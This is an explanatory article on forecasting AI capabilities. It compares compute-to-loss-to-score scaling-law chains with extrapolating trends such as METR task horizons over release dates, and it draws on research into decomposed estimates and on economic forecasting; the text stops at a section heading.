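# Compute-chain models and direct extrapolation in forecasting AI capabilities

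## What is being forecast, and the three ways to do it

Forecasting AI capabilities means estimating how well AI systems will do on some measurable task. The measure may be a language model's score on a fixed test or the length of the jobs an AI system can finish. Developers use these forecasts to plan expensive training runs, and researchers and governments use them to judge how soon systems will reach capabilities they need to prepare for. Some forecasters predict results from the resources that go into a model, chiefly computing power. Others extend the trend in past results.

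### The quantities

A language model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Training adjusts them using text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates it at about six operations per parameter per token, or C ≈ 6ND for N parameters and D tokens. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. By this formula, its training compute was about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

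Loss measures a model's error in predicting the next token. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over the text, so lower is better. For models limited only by their size, Kaplan and colleagues fitted the formula L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters. At 1.5 billion parameters, the largest size in their experiments, this gives a loss of about 2.30, equivalent to a geometric average probability of about 10% for the correct token. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95 and raises that probability to roughly 11%.

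A formula of this kind, which gives loss or score as a function of model size, data or compute, is a scaling law. In the version for compute the exponent is 0.050, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, provided that the developer picks the best model size for each budget. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a law with both size and data in it to more than 400 training runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

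Here E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the added loss from a finite model and from finite training. The curve may not hold beyond the runs used to fit it. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, since different experimental regimes can have different slopes.

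Most people outside a laboratory want to know what a model can do rather than its loss. Researchers measure this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. Chinchilla, for example, answered 67.5% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

A percentage has a ceiling and is hard to compare across tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a different unit, the task horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on tasks from a few seconds to many hours long, ran AI models on the same tasks, and fitted for each model a curve of the form

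probability of success = σ(β · (log h − log t))

where t is the human time for the task, β is the steepness of the curve and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. When t equals h the probability is one half, so h is the 50% task horizon. OpenAI's model o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. For comparison, writing a script to convert a data file from one format to another took people 56 minutes, and speeding up a trading simulation with custom graphics-processor code took them eight hours.

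The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how many hours it takes people, not how long the AI system works. At that length, the system's success rate varies by task rather than being 50% on each one. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeds on around a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always fails on another third, and varies on the rest.

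### Where the methods come from

Work on loss came first. Kaplan and colleagues showed in 2020 that loss falls smoothly over many orders of magnitude of compute, and in 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues revised the advice on how to divide compute between model size and training text. Kaplan's fits implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and the training text only 1.8 times longer, while Hoffmann's implied that both should grow equally. Meanwhile, Finnveden and Owen began fitting benchmark scores to compute or to predicted loss, using straight lines and S-curves. The research group Epoch AI relied on Owen's results when it argued in *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* that compute is the main driver of progress and that performance is fairly predictable from it. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of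 Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) fitted their laws to about 100 public models from many developers instead of training new ones. The task horizon followed in 2025, and its trend line requires no data on compute.

### Three methods in symbols

The compute chain goes from compute to loss and from loss to the score:

score = g(loss(compute))

Direct extrapolation fits the score to the calendar:

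score = f(date)

A third method also runs on the calendar, but passes through a capability score, one number per model estimated from its results on many benchmarks:

score = h(capability score(date))

For a percentage score, f, g and h are usually S-shaped because the score must stay between 0 and 100%. A task horizon has no upper limit, and Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to its logarithm.

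A forecaster makes two separate choices. The first is whether the input is compute or the date. The second is whether to predict the score directly from that input or through an intermediate step, which may be the loss or a capability score. Calling the compute chain "structural" and the other two methods "direct" combines these choices into one label. Together they allow six combinations, and researchers have used at least five.

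Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted score directly from compute. For models with a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, they fitted −log Q = A/C^α, where Q is accuracy and C is training compute. They contrast this with Chen and colleagues (2024), who fitted loss to compute and then score to loss. Ruan and colleagues used a small set of capability scores, instead of loss, as the intermediate step. Within a family of models that share a recipe, these scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, but families differ in how much capability they get from the same compute. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used release date as the input and either PC-1 or Elo as the intermediate. PC-1 is a weighted average of benchmark results that captures as much as possible of the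 variation among models. Elo is a rating computed from people's votes between pairs of answers rather than from benchmarks.

| Intermediate quantity | Input: compute | Input: date |
|---|---|---|
| None (one-step fit) | Krajewski and colleagues: compute → accuracy | Kwa and colleagues: release date → task horizon |
| Loss | Chen and colleagues: compute → loss → score | No well-known example |
| Capability score | Ruan and colleagues: compute → capability scores → score | Pimpale and colleagues: release date → PC-1 or Elo → score |

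A plausible explanation for the empty cell is that loss depends on the text and on how software cuts it into tokens, so a trend in the loss of the best models over time would mix numbers from different developers that are not comparable.

The table helps in reading claims that one approach beats another. Krajewski and colleagues call their method "direct" and report that it extrapolates better than a two-stage procedure, but both of the methods they compared start from compute. Their result concerns the value of an intermediate step and has no bearing on whether a forecaster should use compute or the calendar. In the other direction, the two-step fits that Pimpale and colleagues ran from release dates contain no compute, and someone who reads "two-step" as "models the causes" will misjudge them. (They backtested six methods, including fits from compute, against one another.)

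An intermediate step may also add less than it seems to. Pimpale and colleagues fit the capability score z as a straight line in the date, z = c · date + d, and the benchmark score as σ(e · z + f), where c, d, e and f are fitted constants. Substituting the first equation into the second gives σ(ec · date + ed + f), which is an S-curve in the date, like their one-step fit. The argument for two steps here is therefore about data and noise. Pimpale and colleagues could fit the second step on all available models rather than only the best ones, and z can pool results from many tests, which can reduce noise.

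### When will the task horizon reach one working month?

The methods can be compared by asking when a model will first have a 50% task horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, on software tasks like METR's. Kwa and colleagues chose a month partly because new employees start to be useful after about that long, so a system with that horizon might pick up the context of a job as a new employee does. Between 2019 and early 2025 the horizon doubled every 207 days, and extending that trend gave a central date of mid-2029. The 80% interval starts in mid-2028. The paper gives its end as mid-2031 in the introduction and mid-2030 in the discussion, and the second date fits better with the stated width of about two years. Extending the steeper trend of 2024 and early 2025 gave a date of 2027 or even late 2026.

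Later models have moved the starting point of the extrapolation. METR had warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its older tasks, and *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which extends the same trend to 167 hours, leaves out models measured above 16 hours. In November 2026 METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with tasks far longer than those in the original suite. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks of about a human work week and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Going from 40 hours to 167, about a month of work, takes slightly more than two doublings. That would take seven or eight months at the reported pace, putting it in 2027,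 and about fourteen months at the older pace of one doubling every 207 days. The inputs are rough and third-hand, but the two estimates differ only because they take the doubling time from different periods.

A forecast also depends on the choice of tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on tasks where success takes judgment, and that when models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful. Models may therefore be able to do a month of work with a checkable result well before they can do a month of open-ended research.

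### Three different jobs

Three people could ask about the 167 hours and need different forecasts.

A developer may want to know whether the next model it trains will pass the mark. It generally knows the compute budget in advance and, as Hoffmann and colleagues point out, can usually train a model of that size only once. But it can train small models with the same recipe (architecture, data and training method) and extrapolate from their results. This forecast does not use dates. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance this way, predicting a measure of success on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from runs with a thousandth of the compute. Such a forecast holds only if the recipe stays fixed. Chinchilla and an earlier model, Gopher, used the same compute budget, yet Chinchilla scored over seven points higher on MMLU because its developers divided the budget differently between parameters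 and text.

An outside forecaster may ask when any developer's model will get there. This is a question about the frontier, the best-performing models at a given date, and recipes at the frontier keep changing. A compute chain now needs two more forecasts, one for the growth of training compute C and one for algorithmic progress, the yearly factor by which better methods reduce the compute needed for the same result:

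score(date) = g(loss(A(date) × C(date)))

A is the accumulated gain in efficiency since a reference date, and the product A × C is effective compute. Fitting scores to release dates captures growth in both efficiency and compute without measuring either. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that this is why release dates predict scores. They also preferred dates for their own forecasts because the training compute of most frontier models is no longer public.

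A policymaker may ask when AI would reach a given time horizon if regulation, a chip shortage or a loss of investment slowed the growth of compute. This calls for a conditional forecast, which f(date) cannot provide because it has no term for compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the horizon as a function of effective compute and assumes that algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments. In this model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. Under OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028, the forecast date for a one-month horizon moves from 2029 to 2033. That delay depends on the model's causal assumptions, in particular that research labour, human or automated, cannot make up for missing compute. Even if the trend line had a good forecasting record,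 that would not be evidence against the delay, because compute grew at a steady rate throughout the years that set the trend.

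## Whether to split a forecast into parts

A compute chain splits one forecast into several, whereas extending a trend takes a single estimate. Researchers who study judgement call this decomposition, and since the 1970s they have tested in experiments whether it makes people's estimates more accurate. It often helps when people have little idea of the answer, but it can make their estimates worse when they already have a fair idea. Economists have studied a related choice in fitted models, where the better method also depends on the problem.

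### Experiments on human estimates

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, gave 151 students at the Wharton School up to five questions whose answers the researchers already knew. About half answered directly. The rest answered a series of smaller questions, and the researchers combined their answers by simple arithmetic. One of the direct questions was how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970. Students given the split version estimated the population, the size of the average family, the percentage of families with a camera, the percentage of those with a Polaroid, the packs used per Polaroid owner and the percentage of packs that were colour film.

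The error ratio was the larger of the estimate and the true value divided by the smaller. If the true value is 10, estimates of 2 and 50 both have a ratio of 5, and a perfect estimate has a ratio of 1. Three groups of students produced 13 comparisons between direct and split estimates. Splitting did significantly better in nine of them and worse in one. It helped most on the hardest questions. In one group, the median ratio for the number of American families was 1.3 with either method. When the same group estimated how many handwritten postcards Philadelphia's high schools had sent in for a radio contest, the median direct estimate was wrong by a factor of 831 and the median split estimate by a factor of 148.

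Nineteen years later, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) narrowed this claim in *Judgmental Decomposition*. They suspected that splitting helps mainly with quantities that are very large and very uncertain, because people have poor intuition for large numbers and tend to guess too low. They first looked at published data from a 1988 study. For six such quantities, direct estimates were wrong by a factor of about 99 and split estimates by a factor of 3. For five smaller and more familiar quantities, direct estimates were wrong by a factor of 1.8 and split estimates by a factor of 2.3.

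They then ran a new experiment with 280 people and ten questions, assigning people at random to the direct or the split version. The table gives the average error ratio for each question. In the last column, a number above 1 means that splitting helped.

| Quantity (United States unless stated) | Direct | Split | Direct ÷ split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car accidents per year | 93.33 | 1.86 | 50 |
| Area in square miles | 33.88 | 1.70 | 20 |
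| Bushels of wheat grown per year, world | 45.71 | 6.92 | 6.6 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 17.38 | 10.00 | 1.7 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 19.95 | 15.85 | 1.3 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.76 | 10.96 | 0.7 |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin in inches | 1.82 | 1.41 | 1.3 |
| Number of presidents | 1.23 | 1.35 | 0.9 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 10.45 | 19.50 | 0.5 |
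| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 4.89 | 46.77 | 0.1 |

Splitting helped on five of the first six quantities, which are the large ones, but only the three largest gains were statistically significant. Dividing one error ratio by the other gives a median gain of about four times. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the typical gain as roughly 20-fold, but their figure, 19.78, is the median difference between the two ratios. Splitting made estimates of the four small quantities worse overall, mostly because of the question about Argentine immigrants.

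The size of the number may matter less than whether people know the parts better than the whole. For six of the questions, the researchers compared how widely people's answers varied on the parts and on the whole. By this measure, the parts were easier for the coin, the presidents and the wheat, and splitting helped on two of these and made little difference on the third. The parts were no easier for *TV Guide*, the bank failures and the Argentine immigrants, and splitting did worse on all three. This pattern fits the results for the coin, a small number on which splitting helped, and for *TV Guide*, a large one on which it did not, though six questions are few to generalise from.

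The question about car accidents illustrates how the large gains came from removing a shared bias, not from reducing disagreement. The true figure was 24.1 million. The middle half of the direct guesses ran from 100,000 to about 1.5 million, so people roughly agreed on an answer that was far too low. The middle half of the split estimates ran from 1.2 million to 63 million, a wider range that included the true figure. (Quartiles that far apart imply an average error ratio of at least 2.7, so the published 1.86 is probably too low, but either is far better than 93.)

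Other experiments had less encouraging results. In *Divide and conquer?*, Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993) asked people for probability distributions over almanac quantities, either directly or through parts that the experimenters or the participants chose. Neither kind of splitting significantly affected the accuracy of the central estimates or their calibration, which is how well stated probabilities match the frequency of outcomes. Direct estimates tended to be too low, while split estimates tended to be too high. Small overestimates of the parts could explain the high split estimates, since multiplying three parts that are each 20% too high gives a product 73% too high. In the same year, Hora, Dodd and Hora found splitting more accurate for three quantities, including the sales of a drugstore chain in Hawaii. All three had true values of at least eight digits, and MacGregor and Armstrong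 count the result as support for their own.

Splitting does little to reduce overconfidence. In the 1994 experiment, people who estimated directly expected 38.9% of their answers to fall within 10% of the truth, and 10.9% did. With split questions, the figures were 32.6% and 9.0%. *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks* (1997) reports a similar problem with real forecasts. Advanced programming students estimated how long their software projects would take, and almost half of the actual times fell in the outermost 1% tails of their estimated distributions. Estimating each subtask separately did not widen the distributions.

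Most of these studies used facts that someone could look up, and there is less evidence on forecasts. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who found few controlled comparisons of split and whole forecasts. In one of them, a 1990 experiment by Edmundson, people who extended a time series did better when they estimated its trend, seasonal pattern and random component separately. The reviewers also cite Goodwin and Wright's warning that splitting can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole or the extra questions tire people out.

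The experiments support splitting when people find the whole hard to judge and know the parts better. MacGregor and Armstrong add that errors in the parts should not be strongly positively correlated. Errors in the same direction compound when the parts are multiplied, so two parts that are each 20% too high make the product 44% too high. In *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, a chapter in the 2001 handbook *Principles of Forecasting*, MacGregor repeats that products are especially sensitive to correlated errors. He advises splitting only when the estimator can judge the parts more accurately or more confidently than the target.

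### How errors add up

A forecaster can check these conditions with a calculation. Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, derived the random error of a split probability estimate from the properties of its parts and compared it with the error of a direct estimate. For a product the derivation is short. Suppose the target Y is the product of three parts:

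Y = X₁ × X₂ × X₃

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the errors on the log scale also add:

e = e₁ + e₂ + e₃

If part i has an error with standard deviation σᵢ, and the errors of parts i and j have correlation ρᵢⱼ, the variance of the total error is

Var(e) = σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + 2(ρ₁₂σ₁σ₂ + ρ₁₃σ₁σ₃ + ρ₂₃σ₂σ₃)

The terms in the bracket are the covariances, which are zero if the errors are independent and positive if the parts tend to be wrong in the same direction.

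The effective compute of a future frontier model is such a product. A forecaster could multiply the money spent on the training run, the number of operations per dollar and the gain in algorithmic efficiency. Suppose each part has a typical error of 0.2 in natural logarithms, a factor of about 1.22 in either direction, and a direct estimate of effective compute has a typical error of 0.3, a factor of 1.35.

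If the errors are independent, the variance is 3 × 0.04 = 0.12, and the error of the product is √0.12, or about 0.35. The direct estimate is better, although the forecaster knows every part better than the whole. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the covariances add 2 × 3 × 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.12, which doubles the variance to 0.24 and raises the error to 0.49, a factor of 1.63. A single wrong assumption could cause such a correlation. Someone who expects the investment boom to continue will probably forecast more spending on training and more research on algorithms, and if the boom ends, both forecasts will be too high.

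Splitting the forecast gives a smaller error than the direct estimate when the correlation between each pair of errors is below −0.125. At a correlation of −0.25, for example, the variance falls to 0.12 − 0.06 = 0.06 and the error to about 0.24.

For n parts with equal errors σ and equal correlations ρ, the rule simplifies to

error of the product = σ × √(n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

To match a direct error of 0.3, three parts with independent errors can each have an error of at most 0.3/√3, or 0.17. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit falls to 0.12. Knowing each part slightly better than the whole is therefore not enough, and each added part lowers the limit further. Knowing a part exactly raises the limit. For example, if a developer has announced its training budget, the calculation above has only two uncertain parts. With independent errors, the total error then falls to √0.08,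 or 0.28, which is slightly better than the direct estimate.

Variance measures only the scatter of the errors. Steady biases also add up across the parts, and the typical size of the total error is √(bias² + variance). In the example, a direct estimate that was too low by 0.5 on average would have a typical error of √(0.25 + 0.09), or 0.58. This is larger than the typical error from combining the parts, even with a correlation of 0.5, if the parts have no bias. In the car-accident question, the direct guesses were far too low, so splitting the question improved accuracy despite the wider scatter.

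The links of a compute chain are functions rather than factors, so the rule needs a weight. For small errors,

error in score ≈ s × (error in predicted loss) + (error of the loss-to-score curve)

Here s is the slope of the curve, which magnifies errors in loss wherever the curve is steep. Writing σ_L and σ_g for the standard deviations of the two errors and ρ for their correlation, the variance of the score error is

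s²σ_L² + σ_g² + 2sρσ_Lσ_g

The slope is negative because a higher loss goes with a lower score, so a positive correlation between the two errors makes them partly cancel. This happens, for example, when the predicted loss is too high and the curve gives too high a score at every loss.

### Probabilities of events

A common way to split a forecast is to list several things that must all happen, give each a probability and multiply the probabilities. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* reports that several critics think this method reliably gives too low a probability, and finds the evidence for the method weak. A small bias repeated in every step has a large effect. Five steps at 80% each give 33%, while five at 90% give 59%. The forecaster also has to estimate each probability assuming that the earlier steps have happened. If the same conditions favour all the steps, multiplying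 probabilities estimated without that assumption gives too low an answer.

Splitting a probability by scenario produces a weighted average, which can have a smaller error than the estimates that go into it. For example, the chance that a model reaches some task horizon by 2030 is the average of its chance if compute growth continues and its chance if growth slows, weighted by the probability of each scenario. Suppose those chances are 70% and 30%, and growth has a 50% chance of continuing. If all three estimates have independent errors of 10 percentage points, the combined estimate of 50% has an error of only about 8 points.

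Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher (1996), in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, tested this kind of split in two experiments. Graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions, giving probabilities either directly or through a related event. The split answers were more accurate, and more consistent when the students retook the questionnaire. This is good evidence for scenario forecasts, but not for long products of probabilities, in which errors accumulate instead of averaging out.

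### A parallel from economics

An economist who wants to predict unemployment a year ahead from monthly data can fit a model of one month's change and apply it twelve times, or fit a model that jumps twelve months at once. In the simplest case the one-month model is

y(t + 1) = a + b × y(t)

and repeated use multiplies today's value by b¹² (plus a constant). Economists call this the iterated forecast. The alternative, which they call the direct forecast, estimates a separate coefficient for the twelve-month jump:

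y(t + 12) = c + d × y(t)

(The word "direct" has a narrower meaning here than in direct extrapolation, since both methods extend a series over time without modelling its causes.)

The choice is a trade-off between bias and variance. The iterated method estimates its coefficients more precisely, but if the one-month model is wrong, the error compounds with each repetition. The direct method avoids this compounding by fitting the twelve-month relationship itself, but its coefficients are noisier. With unlimited data, if the model includes too few past months, the direct forecast's error is never larger than the iterated forecast's and is typically smaller. Simple models of the economy are rarely correct, so economic theorists tended to favour the direct method.

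Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006), in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*, tested both methods on 170 monthly series for the American economy from 1959 to 2002. They forecast 3, 6, 12 and 24 months ahead, each time fitting the models only to data available before the forecast. The iterated forecasts were usually more accurate, by a modest margin that grew with the forecast horizon. The direct method did better for wages, prices and money when the iterated models used only a few past months of data, but its advantage disappeared once they included more.

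So the better-estimated model usually forecast more accurately, even though it was probably wrong in detail. Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann reached a similar conclusion from theory and simulations in *Variable Selection and Inference for Multiperiod Forecasting Problems*. Iterated forecasts do better when estimation error is the main concern, as with small samples and distant horizons, but direct forecasts may do better when the model misdescribes how the series evolves.

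The twelve steps of an iterated forecast all use the same coefficient, so an error in it affects every step. With b = 0.96 instead of 0.95, the twelve-month multiplier is 0.61 instead of 0.54. An iterated forecast can still be more accurate than a direct one because the coefficient is estimated precisely. Shared errors are a reason for caution about splitting a forecast, but they outweigh the benefits only if they are large enough.

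### What carries over to a compute chain

The largest gains in the experiments arose because people have trouble with large numbers. This problem doesn't affect a curve fitted on a logarithmic scale, where 10^26 FLOP is just 26. The results of Armstrong and colleagues are therefore no evidence that a fitted chain from compute to score will beat a fitted trend. They apply more closely to inputs that people guess. Someone estimating how many operations the largest training run of 2030 will use may well do better by estimating the budget and the price of computing separately.

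The economic evidence is closer to AI forecasting in that it concerns fitted models. Records of frontier AI results cover only a few years, so the steadier estimates of a multi-step method should be valuable. But an iterated forecast repeats one well-measured relationship, while a compute chain joins different relationships, and the forecaster may know one of them much less well than the others. A chain gains precision only if its links can use data that a one-step fit cannot, as the second step did for Pimpale and colleagues. Where both methods rely on the same training runs, a one-step fit may do better, as it did for Krajewski and colleagues, because it avoids any mistake in the shape of the intermediate curve.

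The rule for adding errors applies to both people and fitted models, but whether it supports splitting a forecast depends on what is being forecast. A developer planning one training run has to account only for errors in the later links of the chain. Someone forecasting the frontier also has to account for errors in predicting future compute and algorithmic progress, and so has much more reason to consider a direct forecast.

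Some errors in a chain cancel out. Suppose a developer's test text is unusually easy, so that every model's measured loss is too low by 0.1. The predicted loss for the next model will also be too low by 0.1, but so will every loss used to fit the loss-to-score curve, so the predicted score stays the same. The errors don't cancel if the forecaster takes the law for loss from one developer's measurements and the loss-to-score curve from another's.

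Other errors cancel only while the trend continues, so a chain can forecast the trend well for years and still be wrong about a slowdown. Suppose effective compute grows twelvefold a year, and a researcher who knows this divides it into fourfold growth in compute and threefold growth in efficiency. If the true factors are 5 and 2.4, the two errors cancel and don't affect forecasts of the trend. But if compute stops growing while efficiency keeps improving at the same rate, the researcher will expect effective compute to triple each year, when it will actually grow 2.4-fold.

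Forecasting a slowdown still requires some kind of split, because compute needs its own term. Economists face the same situation when they forecast under a stated path for one variable. According to *An empirical investigation of direct and iterated multistep conditional forecasts*, they use iterated models far more often than direct ones for this purpose, even though there are theoretical reasons to think direct models are more robust to misspecification.

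### A checklist for splitting

1. If the question is what happens when one input changes, such as compute under a cap, split the forecast so that this input has its own term. The remaining points then help to decide how many other parts to use.
2. Estimate how wrong the direct forecast is likely to be, from its past errors if possible. Look for a steady bias as well as scatter. If both are small, leave the forecast whole.
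3. Write down the error of each part on the same scale. For n independent parts of a product with equal errors, each error must be below the direct error divided by √n.
4. Look for assumptions that would make several parts wrong together, and include the covariances. If their size is unknown, repeat the calculation with correlations of 0 and 0.5.
5. Check that each part draws on knowledge or data that the direct forecast cannot use. Merge any part that does not.
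6. Where past data allow, test both versions on results that neither has used. If they perform about equally well, keep both and combine them, with weights that reflect their past errors.

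## Building a chain from compute to loss to benchmark score

To build a compute chain for one planned training run, a developer fits a formula for loss to results from small models, applies it to the planned run, and uses another curve to convert the predicted loss into a benchmark score. Loss forecasts can be very accurate, but score forecasts are less reliable, partly because a small error in loss can become a large error in accuracy.

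### Fitting a law for loss

The developer first trains a ladder, a series of small models that use increasing amounts of compute. All of them follow one recipe, but some settings have to change with scale. For example, longer training usually needs a lower learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. The Marin project built a ladder of open models called Delphi, and *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the model card for one of the smaller models, describes a correction that multiplies the learning rate by (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion. For the largest Delphi model, trained on 628 billion tokens, the correction is 0.19. If such a rule stops working at large scale, the large model will do worse than the curve fitted to the small models predicts, and the fit won't show the problem in advance.

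At each compute budget, the developer can train models of several sizes, giving the smaller ones more text so that every run uses the same compute. Researchers call this an isoFLOP design. Very small models have too few parameters to learn much and very large ones see too little text, so the best size lies in between. A popular shortcut is to fit a parabola to the losses at each budget, read off the size with the lowest loss, and extend the trend in these sizes to the planned budget. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Xu, Elmatad and colleagues, 2026) found that the parabola gives biased answers even on noise-free artificial data. On the published ladder data for Meta's Llama 3, the method recommends too few parameters, an error the paper equates to 6.5% of the compute in a 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP training run.

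The alternative is to fit Hoffmann's law, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, to all the runs at once. The developer looks for the five constants that bring the predicted losses closest to the measured ones. Hoffmann and colleagues obtained E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, although Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) later found these estimates inconsistent with the paper's two other methods. For Chinchilla, the formula gives

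1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Most of this predicted loss is E, which no model can remove. Ten times the compute, split equally between parameters and text, would lower the predicted loss by only 0.07.

Leaving out E is a serious mistake when so little of the loss is left to remove. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) shows this on Pythia, a set of public models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. A formula without E, fitted to the five smallest models, predicted a loss 0.50 too low for the largest. Adding E cut the average error on the three largest models from 22% to 5.9%, or to 10.2% for versions trained on text without duplicates. A formula with five constants fitted the small models better than one with three, but its predictions for the large models were worse.

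### From loss to accuracy

The developer needs an intermediate quantity that changes smoothly with compute and determines the score. The simplest candidate is general loss, measured on a broad sample of text. Measuring it takes little compute and the result has little noise, but most of the text is unrelated to the benchmark. Two models with the same general loss can differ greatly at arithmetic if one was trained on more mathematics.

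The loss on the benchmark's own answers is a closer match to the benchmark score. The developer gives the model each question and measures the probability it assigns to the correct answer. If this rises from 1% to 5% while the probability of a wrong answer stays at 10%, the model still gets the question wrong, but its loss on the correct answer falls by 1.6. Small models can therefore show progress before their accuracy improves. But accuracy on a multiple-choice question also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. If the right answer goes from 20% to 30% while a wrong one goes from 15% to 35%, the loss on the right answer falls, but the model switches to the wrong one.

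For problems with written solutions, researchers often use bits per byte:

bits per byte = total loss in nats / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

Loss is measured in nats when it is calculated with the natural logarithm. A loss of 2.0 nats per token, with 4.5 bytes to a token, is about 0.64 bits per byte. Loss per byte can be compared across models that split text into tokens differently, which matters when a developer adds other organisations' models to its data.

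The curve from the intermediate quantity ℓ to accuracy Q is usually a sigmoid, or S-curve:

Q = σ(−k(ℓ − ℓ₀))

Here ℓ₀ is the loss at which accuracy reaches 50%, and k is the steepness. If ℓ is the general loss, substituting the law for loss gives the whole chain:

Q(N, D) = σ(−k(E + A/N^α + B/D^β − ℓ₀))

With a predicted loss of 1.94, a steepness k of 10 and a midpoint ℓ₀ of 2.00, the forecast is σ(0.6), or 65%. To estimate k and ℓ₀, the developer needs some models that score well above chance, and its own ladder may not contain any.

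Meta's Llama 3 team (2024) solved this problem by adding older models. Its ladder, which *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) uses in digitised form, has 133 runs at ten compute budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP. The team used these runs to predict the loss on the correct answers to ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. It then fitted a sigmoid from this loss to accuracy, using both the ladder and the more capable Llama 2 models. The largest Llama 3 model used 3,800 times the ladder's largest compute budget, and the forecast only slightly underestimated its accuracy.

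Gadre and colleagues (2025) made a similar forecast for models trained on far more text than is optimal for their size. Developers often prefer such models because small models are cheaper to run. They trained 104 models and predicted the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 900 billion tokens from experiments with 300 times less compute. They then used a power law, rather than a sigmoid, to relate perplexity (e raised to the loss) to the average error over many tasks. An average is easier to predict than a single benchmark because the irregularities of individual tasks partly cancel, but it provides less information about any one ability.

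### Marin's forecasts for Delphi

Researchers usually test scaling laws after they know the results, when they can easily choose a formula that happens to fit. Marin preregistered its forecast, putting it on record before the result existed. It fit the scaling law to models trained with about 300 times less compute than the largest run. Marin's *About Delphi* describes that run, which trained a 25-billion-parameter model using 10^23 FLOP. The final loss was within 0.2% of the forecast.

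*Meta Models* (2026) compares several methods on this run and six smaller ones, at 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP. Marin's own forecast had an average error of 0.018 nats on a varied collection of test texts, compared with 0.149 nats for a standard Hoffmann formula fitted to 81 runs of at most 3 × 10^20 FLOP. The fitting method therefore mattered a great deal, even with a consistent recipe.

Marin later repeated the exercise with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reported a forecast loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active at a time. The actual loss was lower than forecast. Loss also extrapolates well in at least one field other than language. In *Predict before you train* (2026), a law fitted to small particle-physics models predicted the losses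 of five larger ones to within 0.66%, at up to 113 times the compute.

Marin also used Delphi to forecast scores on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The intermediate quantity was the log-probability of the answer options for multiple-choice tests and bits per byte for written solutions. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, set out the method for GSM8K in two formulas:

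bits per byte = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

accuracy = σ(b₀ + b₁ × bits per byte)

L∞ is the floor, C is training compute, and b₁ is negative because accuracy rises as bits per byte fall. Compute is the only input needed because the recipe determines the model size and the amount of text for each compute budget.

Delphi models below about 10^21 FLOP score close to chance on these benchmarks. Marin therefore fitted the sigmoid to models from outside the ladder, and its evaluation suite includes Qwen 3, Llama 2 and 3, and OLMo 2 for reference. This assumes that a given number of bits per byte implies the same accuracy whatever the recipe. It also requires outside models at least as capable as the planned one, which a developer training the most capable model in the world will not have. The model card gives an error for the loss forecast but none for the benchmark forecasts. When van Adrichem and colleagues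 later retested the method on GSM8K, small errors in bits per byte led to large errors in accuracy.

### Why small loss errors become large score errors

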